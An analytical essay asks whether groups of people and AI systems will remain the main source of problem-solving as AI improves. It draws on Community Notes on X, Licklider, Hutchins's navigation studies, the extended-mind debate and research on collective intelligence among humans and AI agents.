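# Whether human-AI collectives can remain the locus of intelligence as AI scales

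## The question and the ideas behind it

A human-AI collective is a group of people and AI systems that work on shared problems and whose results depend on how they interact. Some researchers hold that the first general intelligence is, or will be, such a collective rather than a single AI system. Their view leaves open whether people would keep contributing to the collective's work as AI systems become more capable, faster and cheaper. A group can still include people long after it stops needing their contributions.

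Community Notes, the fact-checking programme of the social network X, is one such collective, and an unusually well-documented one. Since 2021 volunteers have written short notes that correct misleading posts or add context to them. Other volunteers rate the notes, and X displays a note only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. R Street's *AI Writers on Community Notes*, a think-tank study from June 2026, explains that an algorithm infers each rater's political leaning from the pattern of ratings, then looks for notes with support on both sides, so a large majority from one camp is not enough. In September 2025 X began allowing AI systems to write notes, while people continued to rate them.

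AI now does much of the work that comes before raters vote on a note. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, describe the largest AI writer, which they built and operate at SpaceXAI. A post enters the writer's queue when users of X request a note on it or ask the chatbot Grok whether it is true. One model predicts whether raters are likely to approve a note on the post. Two versions of Grok then search the web and draft notes, other models discard the weak drafts, and the system submits the rest. As votes come in, another model monitors them and withdraws notes that seem likely to fail, sometimes after only three ratings. In June 2026, this writer produced 41% of the notes proposed and 52% of the notes displayed, and received 22% of raters' votes. Miller and colleagues are reporting on their own product, but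 Indicator, an outside publication, found a similar pattern in the first three weeks of May, when eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of all visible notes.

There is a decent case that the intelligence of this arrangement lies in the AI, though people still contribute to it. AI researches and writes about half of the notes readers see, and raters like its work. R Street found that 18.0% of AI notes were displayed between September 2025 and March 2026, compared with 8.9% of human ones. But the AI's developers trained it on years of people's notes and ratings, which taught it what a helpful note looks like. Its notes rely on Reuters, the BBC and professional fact-checkers, so reporters outside the programme supply many of the facts. Human writers also cover posts that the AI does not. Among posts that ended up with a displayed note in June, 30% had drawn no AI proposal and 42% had drawn no human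 one.

The people in the system don't always improve it. The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026) reports a count by NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, in which the programme missed 93.1% of false claims about the American midterm elections. The raters were responsible for some of those misses. DiResta (2026), in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*, describes a rumour that officials had rigged the count in the Los Angeles mayoral election. The governor, the Associated Press and the police all disputed it, and both people and AI systems proposed notes, but none won the agreement between raters from different camps that the programme requires. That requirement also gives the notes that do pass a legitimacy that professional fact-checks lack among people who distrust institutions. The raters clearly affect the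 results, but whether they improve them depends on what the programme is for, and any test of what a person contributes has to allow for that.

### Three readings of the claim

The statement that general intelligence is a human-AI collective can mean at least three things:

1. Human society is already a general intelligence.
2. The first artificial general intelligence will appear as a network that includes people.
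3. Networks that include people will stay ahead of AI working alone as AI scales.

General intelligence here means the ability to solve problems across the whole range of tasks that people can do, whether a single mind, a society or a network has that ability. Writers on the subject tend to shift between three readings of the question, and *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026) touches on all three in a few pages. The question here is whether networks that include people will stay ahead, and answering either of the other two would not settle it.

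The idea that human society is already a general intelligence is at least reasonable, since societies run hospitals and build airliners, which no single person could do. But it describes what people have managed together so far, and is compatible with machines later managing the same things by themselves. It may even support that possibility. If problem-solving gets its power from many different minds checking and correcting one another, then many AI agents can do this too. (An AI agent is an AI system that takes many steps towards a goal, using tools, with little instruction along the way.) Intelligence could therefore be collective without people being a working part of the collective.

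The prediction that artificial general intelligence will arrive as a mixed network falls short for a different reason, which its own proponents have noticed. It could come true with people working only as subcontractors to AI agents. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) use the term "patchwork AGI" for general intelligence that first appears in a network of agents, none of which has it alone. They allow that some members of the network may be human, but concede that this arguably "trivializes" the idea, because a network that includes a person may reach general intelligence easily. They think the important factors are how much the people do and how much say they have. They would still apply the term, in a weaker sense, to a network of agents that sets its own objectives, coordinates its own work, and hires people only for narrow expert jobs or physical tasks.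 Even a network that relied heavily on people at the start might need them less each year.

The locus of intelligence is where a society's most capable problem-solving happens, whether in people, in AI systems, or in groups that combine them. A group is the locus only if it needs both its people and its AI systems to do the work. If a laboratory's AI systems would reach the same results without its scientists, the locus is in the AI systems, no matter how many scientists the laboratory employs.

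Some definitions make this hard to see because they include success as a condition. In *AI-enhanced collective intelligence*, Cui and Yasseri (2024) review research on groups of people and machines. They usefully distinguish collective intelligence, which comes from interaction and mutual feedback, from the "wisdom of crowds", which pools independent judgements, often by averaging them. But they also adopt an earlier description of the hybrid field as a search for ways in which people and computers together act more intelligently than any person, group or computer has before. If this is read as a definition, hybrids cannot fall behind, because a group that did would no longer count as a hybrid intelligence. In the plainer sense used above, a human-AI collective can do worse than its best member, and whether it does is an empirical question. Cui and Yasseri expected such groups to do well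 partly because, in their account, AI in 2024 could not interpret the contextual and cultural meanings of human language. An argument of this kind weakens if machines learn to do what it assumes they cannot.

### What people do in a collective

People can play three roles in a collective, and a person can lose one and keep another. They can supply answers, as a driver does when she overrules the navigation app because she knows a bridge is closed. They can set aims, as a family does when it tells a travel-planning program that it wants a quiet week near the grandparents, so the program searches for that instead of the cheapest flight. They can also take responsibility for the result. An accountant who signs a tax return filled in by software may not have calculated any of the figures, but still answers to the client for any errors.

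In Community Notes these roles have already separated. AI now supplies about half of the answers that readers see. People still set the aims, because users request the notes and raters' votes define what "helpful" means, although the AI writer includes models that predict those votes. Responsibility for a bad note is less clear. DiResta approves every draft from the bot before raters see it. The AI writer that Miller and colleagues describe submits its notes automatically, and they are then checked by a vote among volunteers, none of whom takes responsibility for the outcome.

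### Wells, Licklider and the interim

The idea of a thinking network predates the computers that now make one possible. In lectures and essays of 1936 and 1937, the English novelist H. G. Wells argued that the world already had the knowledge to solve its problems, but that this knowledge was scattered among universities, libraries and specialists who could not reach each other, let alone the public. *World Brain* (Wells, 1938) proposed a permanent world encyclopaedia as the remedy. It would be a "mental clearing house" to receive, sort, summarise and compare what people everywhere were finding out, and it might take "the form of a network" with no single site. Wells hoped it would grow into "a widespread world intelligence conscious of itself".

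People were to do all the thinking in this network. Wells was excited by microfilm, which would let a student anywhere read an exact copy of any book. Editors and summarisers would digest the material. Wells expected there to be thousands of them within several decades, and that they would be among the most distinguished people in the new world. Sorting and summarising are now among the tasks people most readily give to AI. The world brain is a good early statement of the view that intelligence can belong to a network, but it doesn't help predict who the network's members will be.

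J. C. R. Licklider, an American psychologist who had turned to computing, took up that question directly in *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960). The paper begins with the fig tree, which cannot reproduce without the insect that pollinates it, and the insect, which cannot eat without the tree. Licklider envisioned people and computers depending on each other in the same way. He had kept a rough log of his working hours and found that about 85% of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think, by hunting for information, plotting graphs, or converting other people's data into comparable form. He thought computers could take over that preparation, while people would set the goals, form the hypotheses, choose the criteria and judge the results.

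Licklider declined to call some of the large computer-centred systems of the day symbiotic, even though people worked in them. Their designers had aimed at full automation and fallen short, and he observed that the remaining operators mainly did the jobs that had proved infeasible to automate.

Licklider's essay is a manifesto for partnership between people and computers, but he did not expect the partnership to last. To avoid quarrelling with people who believed in thinking machines, he conceded "dominance in the distant future of cerebration to machines alone". Before that, he expected "a fairly long interim" in which people and computers working closely together would make the main intellectual advances. A study group on the Air Force's future needs had estimated that machines alone would not do much thinking or problem-solving of military significance before 1980. By Licklider's reckoning,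 this left five years to develop the symbiosis and 15 years to use it, though he added, "The 15 may be 10 or 500". He also left open how long people would set the goals, saying they would do so "of course, at least in the early years".

A range of 10 to 500 years is not much use as a forecast, but the reasoning behind the partnership is more helpful. Licklider expected the partnership to work because people and computers were so different. People were slow and error-prone but flexible, able to reprogram themselves as new information came in, while computers were fast and accurate but "single-minded", bound to what a programmer had laid down beforehand. On that reasoning, the interim lasts as long as each side can do important things that the other cannot, so it could end at different times in different fields.

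In 1960 Licklider's evidence that machines might one day think for themselves included a program that proved plane geometry theorems at about the pace of Brooklyn high-school students, with similar mistakes. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented an internal AI system's solution to a problem about the equations of fluid motion that had been open for roughly 90 years. The proof shows that the motion can break down in finite time, and it comes with a version in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step. The work took about 10,000 AI agents 88 hours, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026). The working members of this collective were machines, but people at OpenAI chose the problem and published the result under the company's name. Conover's *AI may have solved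 one of math’s biggest puzzles, raising controversy* (2026) reported the next day that the result had caused controversy, and OpenAI's own announcement has a section headed "Concurrent work". Estimates of what AI cannot do have meanwhile become outdated. Tomašev and colleagues, for example, wrote that most models managed software tasks only up to a length of under three hours. Yet the same autumn DiResta found that an AI note writer often could not open the websites of state and local election offices, many of which block bots, and that when a new rumour broke, someone with knowledge of the events still had to find out what had happened.

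## When people and their tools form one thinking system

Wells and Licklider wrote about networks that did not exist yet, but in the 1980s the American cognitive scientist Edwin Hutchins found a working one on the navigation bridge of a US Navy ship. He had gone to sea to study how individual sailors think on the job, and realised after his first study period that much of the thinking was spread across the team. *Cognition in the Wild* (Hutchins, 1995) therefore treats the team, with its charts and instruments, as one computing system. It is the best-known study in distributed cognition, the view that a group of people and tools can think together, and that researchers should study thinking at that level. The book supports in detail the claim that intelligence is collective. Whether it also shows that the collective needs its people depends on what each team member does.

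### One position fix

The ship, which Hutchins calls the Palau, is a helicopter carrier, and its team's job is to guide it through San Diego harbour. On the open sea one sailor usually does the navigation alone. Close to land a team of up to ten takes over and works out the ship's position afresh about every three minutes. Keller and Bazerman (1996), in *Review Symposium*, set out the cycle:

| Step | Who does it | With what |
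|---|---|---|
| Sight three landmarks chosen beforehand and read the direction of each | Two bearing takers, one on each side of the ship | A sight that shows a compass scale |
| Send the readings to the bridge | The bearing takers | An intercom |
| Write the readings down and repeat them aloud | The recorder | The bearing log |
| Draw a line on the chart for each reading | The plotter | The chart and a protractor-like tool called a hoey |
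| Meanwhile, measure the depth of the water | The fathometer operator | A depth gauge |
| Interpret the chart and logs and give orders to the helmsman | The navigator and an assistant | The chart and logs, with radar and satellite readings to compare |

Each sighting gives the plotter one line to draw. If a lighthouse lies due east of the ship, the ship must be somewhere on a line running due west from the lighthouse. Two lines would fix a position, since they cross at a single point, but the team always takes three. Three good lines enclose a small triangle. If one is wrong, the triangle gets bigger, so the plotter notices the mistake while plotting the position.

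Nobody on the bridge follows everything. Seifert and Hutchins point out in *Learning from Error* that to a bearing taker, a bearing may be no more than three digits on a scale, and the plotter has to turn those digits back into a direction. They observed teams on several ships and found surprisingly high rates of error, but the teams caught almost all of their own mistakes. The triangle helped, and so did the sailors' careers. New sailors start by taking bearings and then move up through the team along the same path as the information, so whoever receives a bad number has usually done the job that produced it and knows how it goes wrong. Apparently nobody planned this. Some ships also appoint an evaluator, a qualified navigator who only watches. With one fewer person calculating, the team may make more errors, but it catches more of them.

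The team can also reorganise itself. *Organizing Work by Adaptation* (Hutchins, 1991) describes a ship that lost an important piece of navigational equipment while entering harbour. After a chaotic period, the crew settled into a new division of labour much like one a good designer might have chosen. Much of it emerged without anyone thinking it through, as each sailor adjusted to the demands of the moment. Hutchins
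 argues that the crew as a whole found the solution before any of its members did. This interpretation rests on a single incident, but it is plausible and fits the broader claim that a group can have abilities nobody could predict from studying its members separately.

### A cockpit that remembers its speeds

An airliner's wings are designed for fast flight and cannot hold the plane up at low speeds, so before landing the crew enlarges them by extending panels called flaps and slats. Each flap and slat setting has a minimum safe speed that changes with the plane's weight, so the crew needs a new set of speeds for every landing. Missing this step can cause a fatal accident. Hutchins's *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds* explains how crews of the McDonnell Douglas MD-80 do this without having to memorize the speeds.

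About 25 to 30 minutes before landing, one pilot reads the plane's weight from a gauge and opens a booklet of printed cards at the page for that weight. At 122,000 pounds, the card gives a minimum of 227 knots with flaps and slats in, 177 with the slats out, and a landing speed of 128. The pilot puts the card where both can see it and reads the speeds aloud. Both then slide small markers, called speed bugs, to those speeds on the rims of their airspeed dials. Later, as the plane slows and the needle nears a bug, the pilot who is flying calls for the next setting and the other moves the lever. By then they only have to see how close the needle is to the marker, without recalling or comparing any numbers.

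Hutchins thinks the cockpit as a whole does the remembering, in that it stores a result and uses it later to guide what happens. He considers it a mistake to call the bugs a memory aid, as pilots and psychologists often do, because the pilots' own memories are no better than before, though their job is easier. Pilots also use the equipment in ways its makers never intended. One of the bugs is about ten knots wide at its base, so a pilot can check that the plane is within five knots of its target by seeing whether the needle points at any part of the bug.

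Much of the intelligence in this system is in the booklet. Someone worked out the speeds in advance, so a pilot who picks the right weight automatically gets the right speeds. On planes with flight management computers, crews can look the speeds up on a screen instead.

### Otto's notebook

Clark and Chalmers (1998) argue in *The Extended Mind* that a statement like "the cockpit remembers" can be literally true of a person and an object together. They start from what philosophers now call the parity principle: a process outside the head is part of thinking if we would readily call it thinking had it happened inside the head. Their example is the video game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Rotating a shape in the mind takes about 1,000 milliseconds, while choosing and pressing the rotate button takes about 300. Players often press the button to find out whether the shape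 will fit, so the rotation on the screen serves the same purpose as the rotation in the head.

The best-known case in the paper concerns two people who want to visit a museum. Inga remembers that it is on 53rd Street and goes there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes whatever he learns in a notebook he carries everywhere. He looks up the address and goes there too. Most people would agree that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled the address. Clark and Chalmers say the same of Otto before he opened the notebook, because it does for him what memory does for her. They consider this plausible because Otto rarely acts without consulting the notebook, can easily get at the information in it, and automatically accepts what he reads. He also wrote the information down because he had once consciously accepted it, though they are less sure this is necessary.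 Another person, such as a long-standing partner or a familiar waiter, might also hold some of one's beliefs in this way.

Otto automatically accepts what is written in his notebook, which makes him an awkward model for working with AI. On this account, someone who checks an AI system's answers is treating it as a separate source, as they would another person, so it is not part of their mind. It comes closer to being part of their mind if they accept whatever it produces, which means that a person and an AI system can form a more unified mind because the person exercises less judgement.

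Adams and Aizawa, in *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, think the whole argument rests on a fallacy. They joke that, by Clark's reasoning, a pencil could think that 2 + 2 = 4 because it was coupled to a mathematician. Being connected to a thinking system, however closely, does not make something part of it. The nerve that makes a muscle contract is coupled to the muscle but isn't part of it. To show that the notebook belongs to Otto's mind, one would first have to say what makes a process cognitive. Adams and Aizawa propose that cognitive processes involve representations whose meaning, unlike that of written words, does not depend on social convention, and that these processes work by causal principles so far found only in the brain. They mean this as a claim about cognition as it actually occurs, and Piredda (2017), in *The Mark of the Cognitive and the Coupling-Constitution Fallacy*,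 notes that they accept that extended cognition is logically possible.

Some of their evidence is out of date. They pointed out that brains could process language, recognise faces in varied conditions and drive cars, while computers, phones and DVD players could not. Machines can now do all three, so these abilities are no longer evidence that machines work on different principles from brains, although they may. The warning about coupling doesn't depend on that evidence, and it applies to people as much as to tools. An employee can receive an AI system's messages and click its buttons all day without being part of what solves the problem.

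Clark's reply, *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind* (2006), argues that the objection does not refute the extended mind thesis. Adams and Maher, in *Cognitive Spread*, also deny that there is a fallacy, but they agree that close coupling is not enough to spread thinking across a system. In their view, the system as a whole must take responsibility for what its representations mean.

Another reply avoids defining cognition and borrows a test that scientists use to identify the parts of a mechanism. Gillett, Whyte and colleagues (2022), in *Defending the use of the mutual manipulability criterion*, explain it with two variables. Let Ψ stand for the performance of the whole system and φ for the state of a candidate part, which must lie within the system to begin with. There is good evidence that the candidate is a working part if two things hold:

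1. Changing φ changes Ψ.
2. Changing Ψ, for example by starting or stopping the performance, changes φ.

Their main illustration is fish, some of which seem to use swirls in the water to swim faster than their muscles alone would allow. Researchers tracked the water around swimming fish with lasers and high-speed cameras, and found that surfperch shed swirls that push them forwards, while those of the slower sunfish mostly go sideways. When other researchers added artificial swirls to the water, the fish kept up their swimming with less muscular effort. Since the fish and the swirls affect each other, the swirls are arguably part of the swimming mechanism.

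The plotter on the Palau passes the same test. A bent hoey would move the fix, and a call for a new fix sets the plotter to work. An officer who initials the log without reading it would fail. Each new fix prompts the officer to initial the log, but nothing the officer does alters the fix, so the influence runs only one way. Such an officer is a rubber stamp, someone whose approval the rules require but who gives it whether or not the work is sound.

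Critics say that nobody can carry out the second half of the test cleanly. They argue that the only way to change what a whole system does is to change its parts, so the experimenter may be acting on the candidate directly. Gillett and colleagues concede that the original wording was loose, but argue that no real experiment acts on every part of a system at once. Krickel, in *Extended Cognition, The New Mechanists' Mutual Manipulability Criterion*, argues that the test alone cannot settle whether cognition extends beyond the brain. The test is still useful for finding out who contributes to a collective today. Finding out whether something else could do a contributor's work equally well requires removal and replacement tests.

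### When a group holds a view of its own

A navigation team produces an answer, but it is less obvious that a group can believe or want something. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that some groups can. They define an agent as a system that represents how things are, has motives about how things should be, and can act on both together. Their case for group agents draws on a puzzle about voting.

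Suppose three officers have to decide whether their ship should enter harbour tonight. They agree that it should enter if the channel is deep enough and the weather will hold, and stay out otherwise.

| | Is the channel deep enough? | Will the weather hold? | Should the ship enter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First officer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second officer | Yes | No | No |
| Third officer | No | Yes | No |
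| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each officer is consistent, but the majority is not, since it holds that both conditions are met and that the ship should stay out. In a 2002 paper, List and Pettit proved that the problem is not limited to majority voting. No procedure can guarantee complete and consistent answers to connected questions like these if it accepts any consistent opinions from the members, gives all members equal weight, and settles every question by the same rule, using only the members' opinions on that question.

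A group that wants to be consistent therefore has to organise its reasoning. The officers could vote on the two conditions and let the decision follow. The ship would then enter the harbour even though two of the three officers think it should not. List and Pettit see such cases as a reason to attribute the view to the group itself, since most of its members reject it. The officers could instead vote only on the decision, but the group would then have no agreed reasons for it. Or they could take a trial vote, notice the conflict and talk again. The Community Notes algorithm can also overrule a majority, by rejecting a note that most raters like. The rule for combining opinions shapes what a group concludes, so whoever writes the rule influences the conclusion too.

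### Whether groups have a general ability

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarise this pattern with a single statistical factor. In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (2010), Woolley, Chabris and colleagues looked for the same pattern in groups. They put 699 people into groups of two to five and gave the groups tasks such as visual puzzles, brainstorming, moral judgements and negotiations over limited resources. In the first of two studies, with 40 groups of three, one factor accounted for 43% of the variation in scores across the tasks. The equivalent factor for individuals typically accounts for 30% to 50%.

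The groups' scores on this factor also predicted how well they later played draughts against a computer. The average intelligence of the members and the intelligence of the cleverest member predicted this much less well. Groups tended to score higher when their members were good at judging emotions from photographs of people's eyes and when they shared the talking more evenly. Groups with more women also did better, largely because women scored higher on the eyes test.

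In *The Structure of Group Task Performance* (2017), Credé and Howardson reanalysed data from this and later studies and found little support for a single factor. They argued that low effort could create the appearance of one, since a group that isn't trying will do badly at everything. Bates and Gupta ran three new studies for *Smart Groups of Smart People* (2017) and found differences in group ability, but attributed most of them to the members' individual intelligence. If they are right, the factor is real but is a poor measure of teamwork.

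*Quantifying Collective Intelligence in Human Groups* (Riedl, Kim and colleagues, 2021), the largest analysis since then, favours the original finding. It pooled 22 studies covering 5,279 people in 1,356 groups and again found a general factor. The way members worked together predicted that factor better than their individual skill did. Two of the paper's five authors had also worked on the 2010 study, so it was not a fully independent check. It seems fair to accept that some groups are better than others across a range of tasks, but how much of the difference comes from how they work together is still an open question. All of this evidence is about groups of people, whose abilities fall within the human range, so it doesn't show that sharing the talking evenly would still help if one member were far more capable than the rest.

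### Replacing the crew one seat at a time

Suppose the Navy replaces the Palau's navigation team with machines, one position at a time. First, a camera on each side of the ship replaces the bearing taker there, finding the landmarks and sending the same three digits that a sailor would have read out. A data link then replaces the recorder, and a program draws the plotter's three lines and measures the triangle. The depth gauge starts keeping its own log. Finally, software takes over from the navigator and the assistant, compares the fix with the radar and gives orders to the helm. If each machine does its job as well as the sailor did, the system still produces a good fix every three minutes and still does everything that made it count as a thinking system.

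Distributed cognition gives no reason to stop partway through replacing the sailors with machines. Hutchins describes computation as the passing of representations from one medium to another, whether or not the medium is a person, and he studied how communication affects groups by simulating communities of artificial neural networks. Under the parity principle, the sailors are as replaceable as Otto's notebook, because what matters is the job a process does, not where it happens. Clark and Chalmers do need a person whose mind the tools extend, and no such person remains once the last sailor is replaced. Adams and Aizawa could say that cognition ended when the last person left the bridge. They may be right about how to use the word, but the system would still navigate the ship into harbour. List and Pettit's definition of an agent doesn't mention people, and one of their first examples is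 a small robot that sets fallen cylinders upright.

So distributed cognition alone does not show that a thinking system needs people. The Global Brain Argument, and any other argument that uses it to conclude that the first general intelligence is a human-machine collective, needs a further premise about what the people contribute. The example of the navigation team gives that premise little support. According to Seifert and Hutchins, the ship uses a team near land because the work can exceed what any one person can do. A machine without that limit would not need the team.

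The thought experiment is weakest in assuming that each machine does its job as well as the sailor did. Sailors also do a lot outside their job descriptions, such as overhearing one another's mistakes, training their successors and improvising when equipment fails. Hutchins called them the "glue" that holds the hardware together. The sociologist Bruno Latour, reviewing the book alongside Keller and Bazerman, found this metaphor too vague to explain how the coordination works. Replacing only some of the sailors could be especially damaging. If cameras take all the bearings, future plotters will never have taken one, and they may be worse at spotting a bad reading. Hutchins similarly notes in *The Cognitive Consequences of Patterns of Information Flow* that modern flight decks are easy to use when everything goes right, but that automated ones can create new kinds of problems when something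 goes wrong. These problems are reasons to doubt particular machines, though, and better machines could solve them.

Even if machines perfectly replaced the navigation team, some human roles would remain, because they were never part of fixing the ship's position. Someone outside the team decided that the ship should go to San Diego, and someone will have to answer for it if the ship runs aground. The Navy could also let a machine choose the destination, but that would mean giving up control over what the ship is for, which is a different decision from automating its navigation.

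## The argument that the first general intelligence is a human-machine collective

To show that a thinking network needs its people, an argument has to say what they contribute. Several recent works try to do this, although none of them sets out the whole case. Put together from its various proponents, the argument runs as follows:

1. Human intelligence is already collective.
2. Earlier leaps in intelligence came from new forms of social organisation.
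3. AI systems learn from the record of human social life, and people put them to work within it.
4. A network of diverse agents will reach general intelligence before any single AI system does.
5. People are working members of that network.

The conclusion that the first general intelligence is, or will be, a human-machine collective follows from premises 4 and 5 alone. Premises 1 to 3 are meant to make those two believable.

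Evans and colleagues, whose essay also appeared in *Science*, supply most of the historical case and add that people "remain in the loop". Premise 4 comes from Tomašev and colleagues, who present it as a plausible scenario that safety researchers should prepare for. Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft Research, defended premises 1 and 5 in a November 2025 talk reported in the Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence*. Malone, a professor of management at MIT, made an early version of much of the argument in his book *Superminds* (2018).

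The philosopher Susan Schneider reaches a similar conclusion by another route. Schneider (2024), in *From LLMs to the Global Brain*, calls it the Global Brain Argument and gives it four premises:

1. AI keeps improving until some systems are "hyperintelligent". They either outsmart people at everything or are "savants", with extreme abilities and serious gaps.
2. At least one of these systems becomes a global brain, a worldwide network that works with the leading apps and search engines and adapts as its parts interact.
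3. People become "d-nodes" (dynamical nodes) of the global brain, which means that they both send it information and receive feedback from it.
4. If all of this happens, those people are part of a global brain.

Schneider thinks today's chatbots count as savants and many people are already d-nodes. She cannot tell whether a global brain exists yet, partly because governments may run networks hidden from outsiders, but she expects one within five to ten years.

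### What the history supports

To illustrate the claim that intelligence is already collective, Evans and colleagues describe a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts without understanding what they did for the economy. The accounting system as a whole could do more than the scribe. Weyl goes further and says that superintelligence has existed for thousands of years, in corporations, democracies, religions and cultures. One of his examples is kaizen, a system that Japanese factories adopted after the Second World War. Line workers received carefully chosen information about the rest of the production process and used it to improve their own steps. It is a good example because the workers contributed ideas as well as labour, but it comes from a time when no machine could have supplied the ideas.

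Whether a society counts as a general intelligence depends on the definition, and there is no agreed definition. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) argues that every definition builds in a view about which abilities are worth having. OpenAI's charter uses economically valuable work as the measure. One proposed test requires a machine to turn $100,000 into $1 million within several months. Another, from the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, requires it to go into an average American home and make coffee. Weyl cares less about tasks than about whether a system monitors itself and responds to events with a logic of its own.

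If general intelligence means being able to do the range of tasks that people can do, human societies had it long before there were computers. Premise 1, taken strictly, therefore contradicts the conclusion, because the first general intelligence would be a collective with no machines in it. The argument has to be about the first general intelligence in which machines do a large part of the work.

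Evans and colleagues base their claim about earlier leaps on a few cases. They say that primate intelligence grew with the size of social groups, that language let each generation build on the last, and that writing, law and bureaucracy then stored social intelligence in institutions that outlive their members. Even if this is right, the social pattern may reflect how hard it is to redesign a brain, and so may tell us little about AI. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on what might follow human-level AI, compares three ways in which intelligence can improve: better designs (genes, in the human case), accumulated knowledge, and division of labour. Human genes change slowly, so people's recent gains came mostly from knowledge and co-operation. AI systems offer quick access to their own code, so better individual designs could matter much more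 for them.

The third premise is true to an extent. Language models learn from an enormous quantity of human writing, which Evans and colleagues describe as the record of human social thought. But that dependence is weakening. Genewein and colleagues report that later stages of training, which often use artificial tasks and carefully selected data, have begun to match or overtake the initial training on human text in computing power. They also cite an estimate that high-quality text will run out later this decade. AlphaZero, an earlier Google DeepMind system, became superhuman at chess, shogi and Go by learning from its own games.

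Even if AI systems depended completely on human writing for their training, that would not show that they still need people. Someone who learned French from a teacher can speak it without the teacher present. Weyl gives a better reason for thinking that the connection must continue, which is that AI systems cut off from people lose the feedback that would keep them stable, and are less useful because they are not part of how people work. This may well be true in a factory or a government office, but it is less convincing for work that a program can check by itself, such as a formal proof.

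### Whether a network gets there first

Tomašev and colleagues argue that a network could become general first because individual AI systems have uneven abilities and a network can send each job to whichever agent does it best. In their example, an agent coordinating a financial report asks a second agent to search for news and company filings, a third to extract the figures, and a fourth, which can run code, to analyse the trends. The coordinating agent then writes up the results. None of the four could produce the report alone. They also argue that the best models are too expensive for most tasks, so businesses will buy cheaper specialists, and this market will grow into a network.

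The example is out of date, since many AI agents can now search, read documents and run code by themselves. The economic argument is stronger, because a specialist may stay slightly cheaper than a generalist however far prices fall. It explains why businesses might use a network, but it doesn't show that only a network can do the work.

Size alone certainly doesn't make a network intelligent. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Superminds Test*, tested Moltbook, a social network on which more than two million AI agents post and comment. They used a simple definition of collective intelligence. Let fᵢ be the result that agent i gets alone, I the way in which the agents interact, and g the result of the group. The group is collectively intelligent on a task if

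g(f₁, …, fₙ, I) > max fᵢ

or, in words, if it does better than its best member. The researchers had agents of their own, disguised as ordinary users, post three kinds of task and then waited for replies.

| Task | Posts | Posts with no reply | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very hard exam questions | 2,158 | 98.4% | At least one comment was right on 0.19% of questions, and the discussion as a whole on 0.14% |
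| School arithmetic, with the facts spread across several comments | 103 | 93 | 11 of 17 replies were right |
| Counting: read the last number and post the next | 50 | 35 | 6 of 17 replies were right |

By comparison, two of the models that commonly power these agents answered 7.0% and 15.7% of the exam questions correctly when working alone. On the 35 questions that attracted comments, at least one comment was right 11.4% of the time and the discussion as a whole was right 8.6% of the time. The single models answered 14.3% and 20.0% of those questions correctly. About three quarters of the comments were superficial or irrelevant. The researchers also gave the discussions, with explicit answers removed, to nine models as extra material. Three models scored higher, five scored lower and one scored the same, and no score changed by more than four questions.

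The comparison is a bit unfair to the agents, because the researchers told the single models to answer, whereas nobody on Moltbook has to reply. When agents did try the arithmetic, 11 out of 12 got it right. So the result counts more against Evans and colleagues, who mention Moltbook as an "embryonic" glimpse of a future society of agents, than against Tomašev and colleagues, whose networks have coordinators or markets to make sure someone does the work.

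Organised groups of AI systems do better than single systems, but the gains vary. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes experiments in which several copies of a model reached more accurate answers by criticising one another's over a few rounds. In a "round table" of different models, their variety was critical to the results. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) found that copies of one model generally did better when each checked its own work than when they debated. In one of its tests, ten copies of a small reasoning model debated 100 hard exam questions and raised accuracy from 85% to 90%, but used 14.6 times as much text as a single copy.

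Specialisation doesn't always help either. In *Artificial collectives of specialists and generalists excel at different tasks*, Meluso, Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues (2026) simulated groups of 2 to 16 simple problem-solving programs on 30 mathematical tasks. Specialists could interpret few of the other programs' actions, while generalists could interpret many. When each program could search widely at every step, groups of eight isolated specialists scored 6.7% higher than groups of eight fully connected generalists. When each could search only a little at every step, the generalists scored 7.3% higher. Generalists were also better at tasks that required coordination, and groups of specialists linked by a few generalists were better at balancing conflicting goals. These programs are much simpler than language models, so the percentages won't apply to them, but the study doesn't support the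 idea that a network of specialists has a general advantage.

A single model may also have some of the benefits of a group. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) studied models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. An AI judge compared the reasoning of two such models with that of ordinary models on 8,262 problems. The reasoning models' text was much more likely to contain questions and answers, changes of viewpoint and reconciliation of conflicting views, even after the researchers controlled for length. On a chemistry problem, for example, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 corrected its own mistake about which molecule was involved, while an ordinary model went straight to a wrong answer.

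Kim and colleagues then tested whether this style of reasoning improves the answers. In a small model derived from DeepSeek-R1, they strengthened an internal pattern of activity that normally accompanies expressions of surprise, such as "Oh!". The model's accuracy at Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target, rose from 27.1% to 54.8%. When they pushed the pattern the other way, accuracy fell to 23.8%. In separate training experiments, models developed the conversational style even though the researchers rewarded them only for correct answers in the right format.

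"Society" is a generous word for this, because strengthening the pattern also made the model check its work more often, which a model can do without containing several points of view. The steering experiment also covers only one small model and one arithmetic game. Still, Evans and Agüera y Arcas, who co-wrote the paper, also wrote the essay that cites it as evidence that intelligence is social. If they are right, a single machine can supply the whole society, which weakens the case for including people as much as it strengthens the case for collectives.

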